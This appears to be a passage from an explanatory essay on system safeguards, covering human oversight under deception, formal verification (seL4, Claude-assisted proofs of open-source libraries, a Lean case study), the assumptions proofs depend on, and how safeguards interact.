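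If jamming or deception made one recommendation in ten wrong, the same person would reject 900 bad recommendations and 180 good ones, so 83 per cent of the objections would be correct. Overruling the person, which was sensible in ordinary conditions, would now usually be a mistake, but nothing in the person's manner would reveal the change. An organisation could reduce this risk by telling staff when conditions have changed and by planting errors in routine work to check that people still catch them.

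A human check also protects less if the person sees only what the machine shows. A false sensor reading then misleads both, just as it misleads a complex controller and a supervisor that share a receiver. A second person looking at the same screen adds little and may introduce Sagan's problem of shirking. A separate camera or a telephone call to somebody at the scene is probably more useful.

### What a formal proof covers

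Formal verification can prove that software never fails in a specified way, whereas a test can show that it fails on a particular input. Engineers state a property mathematically, someone constructs a proof that the program has it, and a small, trusted program checks each step. The proof covers every permitted input, however rare, so for that property it protects against an opponent as well as against chance.

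For a long time, proving that code matches its specification took too much work for most software. The best-known example of such a proof is for seL4, an operating system's kernel, the central program that controls what other programs may do. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The work uncovered 144 defects that earlier testing and use had missed.

Language models have greatly reduced the labour of formal software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

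The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Passing shows only that the inputs tried were harmless. Claude proved that the compiled test programs would not crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed.

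The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash, so they are not fully comparable. A navigation program could meet the weaker standard and still report the wrong position. Claude also used the same method to prove a stronger claim, that the Linux kernel's zlib, a data-compression program, follows its published specification.

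All such proofs depend on assumptions about the program's surroundings. Anthropic's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists similar assumptions for the kernel. The hardware must work correctly and stay within its operating conditions, no other device may overwrite the kernel's memory, and about 340 lines of low-level code must be correct. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proof no longer applies.

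Under hostile conditions, a valid proof can stop applying because its assumptions no longer hold. Heat or radiation may take the hardware outside its limits, or an opponent may do so deliberately. Bulusu lists one such attack, in which disturbing a chip's voltage makes it skip an instruction. A proof still helps the defenders, because they can see from it which assumptions they have to protect.

jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports a test of how much a proof achieves in practice. In 105 million runs of a program verified with the proof tool Lean, the program's own code had no memory errors at all. The testing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run. The proof had moved the remaining trouble to the unproved parts, which are a much smaller area to search.

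The specification can be wrong as well. Engineers could prove that the port drone always turns for home when it loses its link, and the thief could rely on that proof as much as the owner. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling whole programs "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what they still have to trust. Keles is concerned that AI has produced far more proofs than experts can review. A computer can check the steps of a proof, but someone still has to judge whether the property is the right one.

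### Which safeguards reduce interactions

In seL4, the size of a change was a poor guide to the complexity it added. The developers had to repair the proof after each change, and the effort this took is a rare measure of how much a change interacts with the rest of a system. One new feature combined a few existing operations and did not change the others. It took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Another changed less than 5 per cent of the code but broke rules that many other parts relied on, and proving the system again took about a person-year.

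Load limits and physical separation reduce interactions. A cap on retries limits the load each sender can put on a server, and separate power supplies remove a route by which one fault can reach two channels. A supervisor is almost as effective if it has its own sensors and a single, simple response. A proof shows that some interactions cannot cause a particular kind of harm, though it does not remove any of them.

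Failover, retries, voting and human approval add interactions, because they respond to other parts and those parts respond to them. They are often worth having because they handle the many small faults that would otherwise stop a system. But they need testing together, under heavy load and with false inputs, because testing each one alone will not show how they affect one another. The port drone's fly-home rule is another such safeguard, but it depends on the receiver that a jammer disables. An inexpensive improvement would be to let the drone land at a nearby emergency pad that it recognises with its camera.
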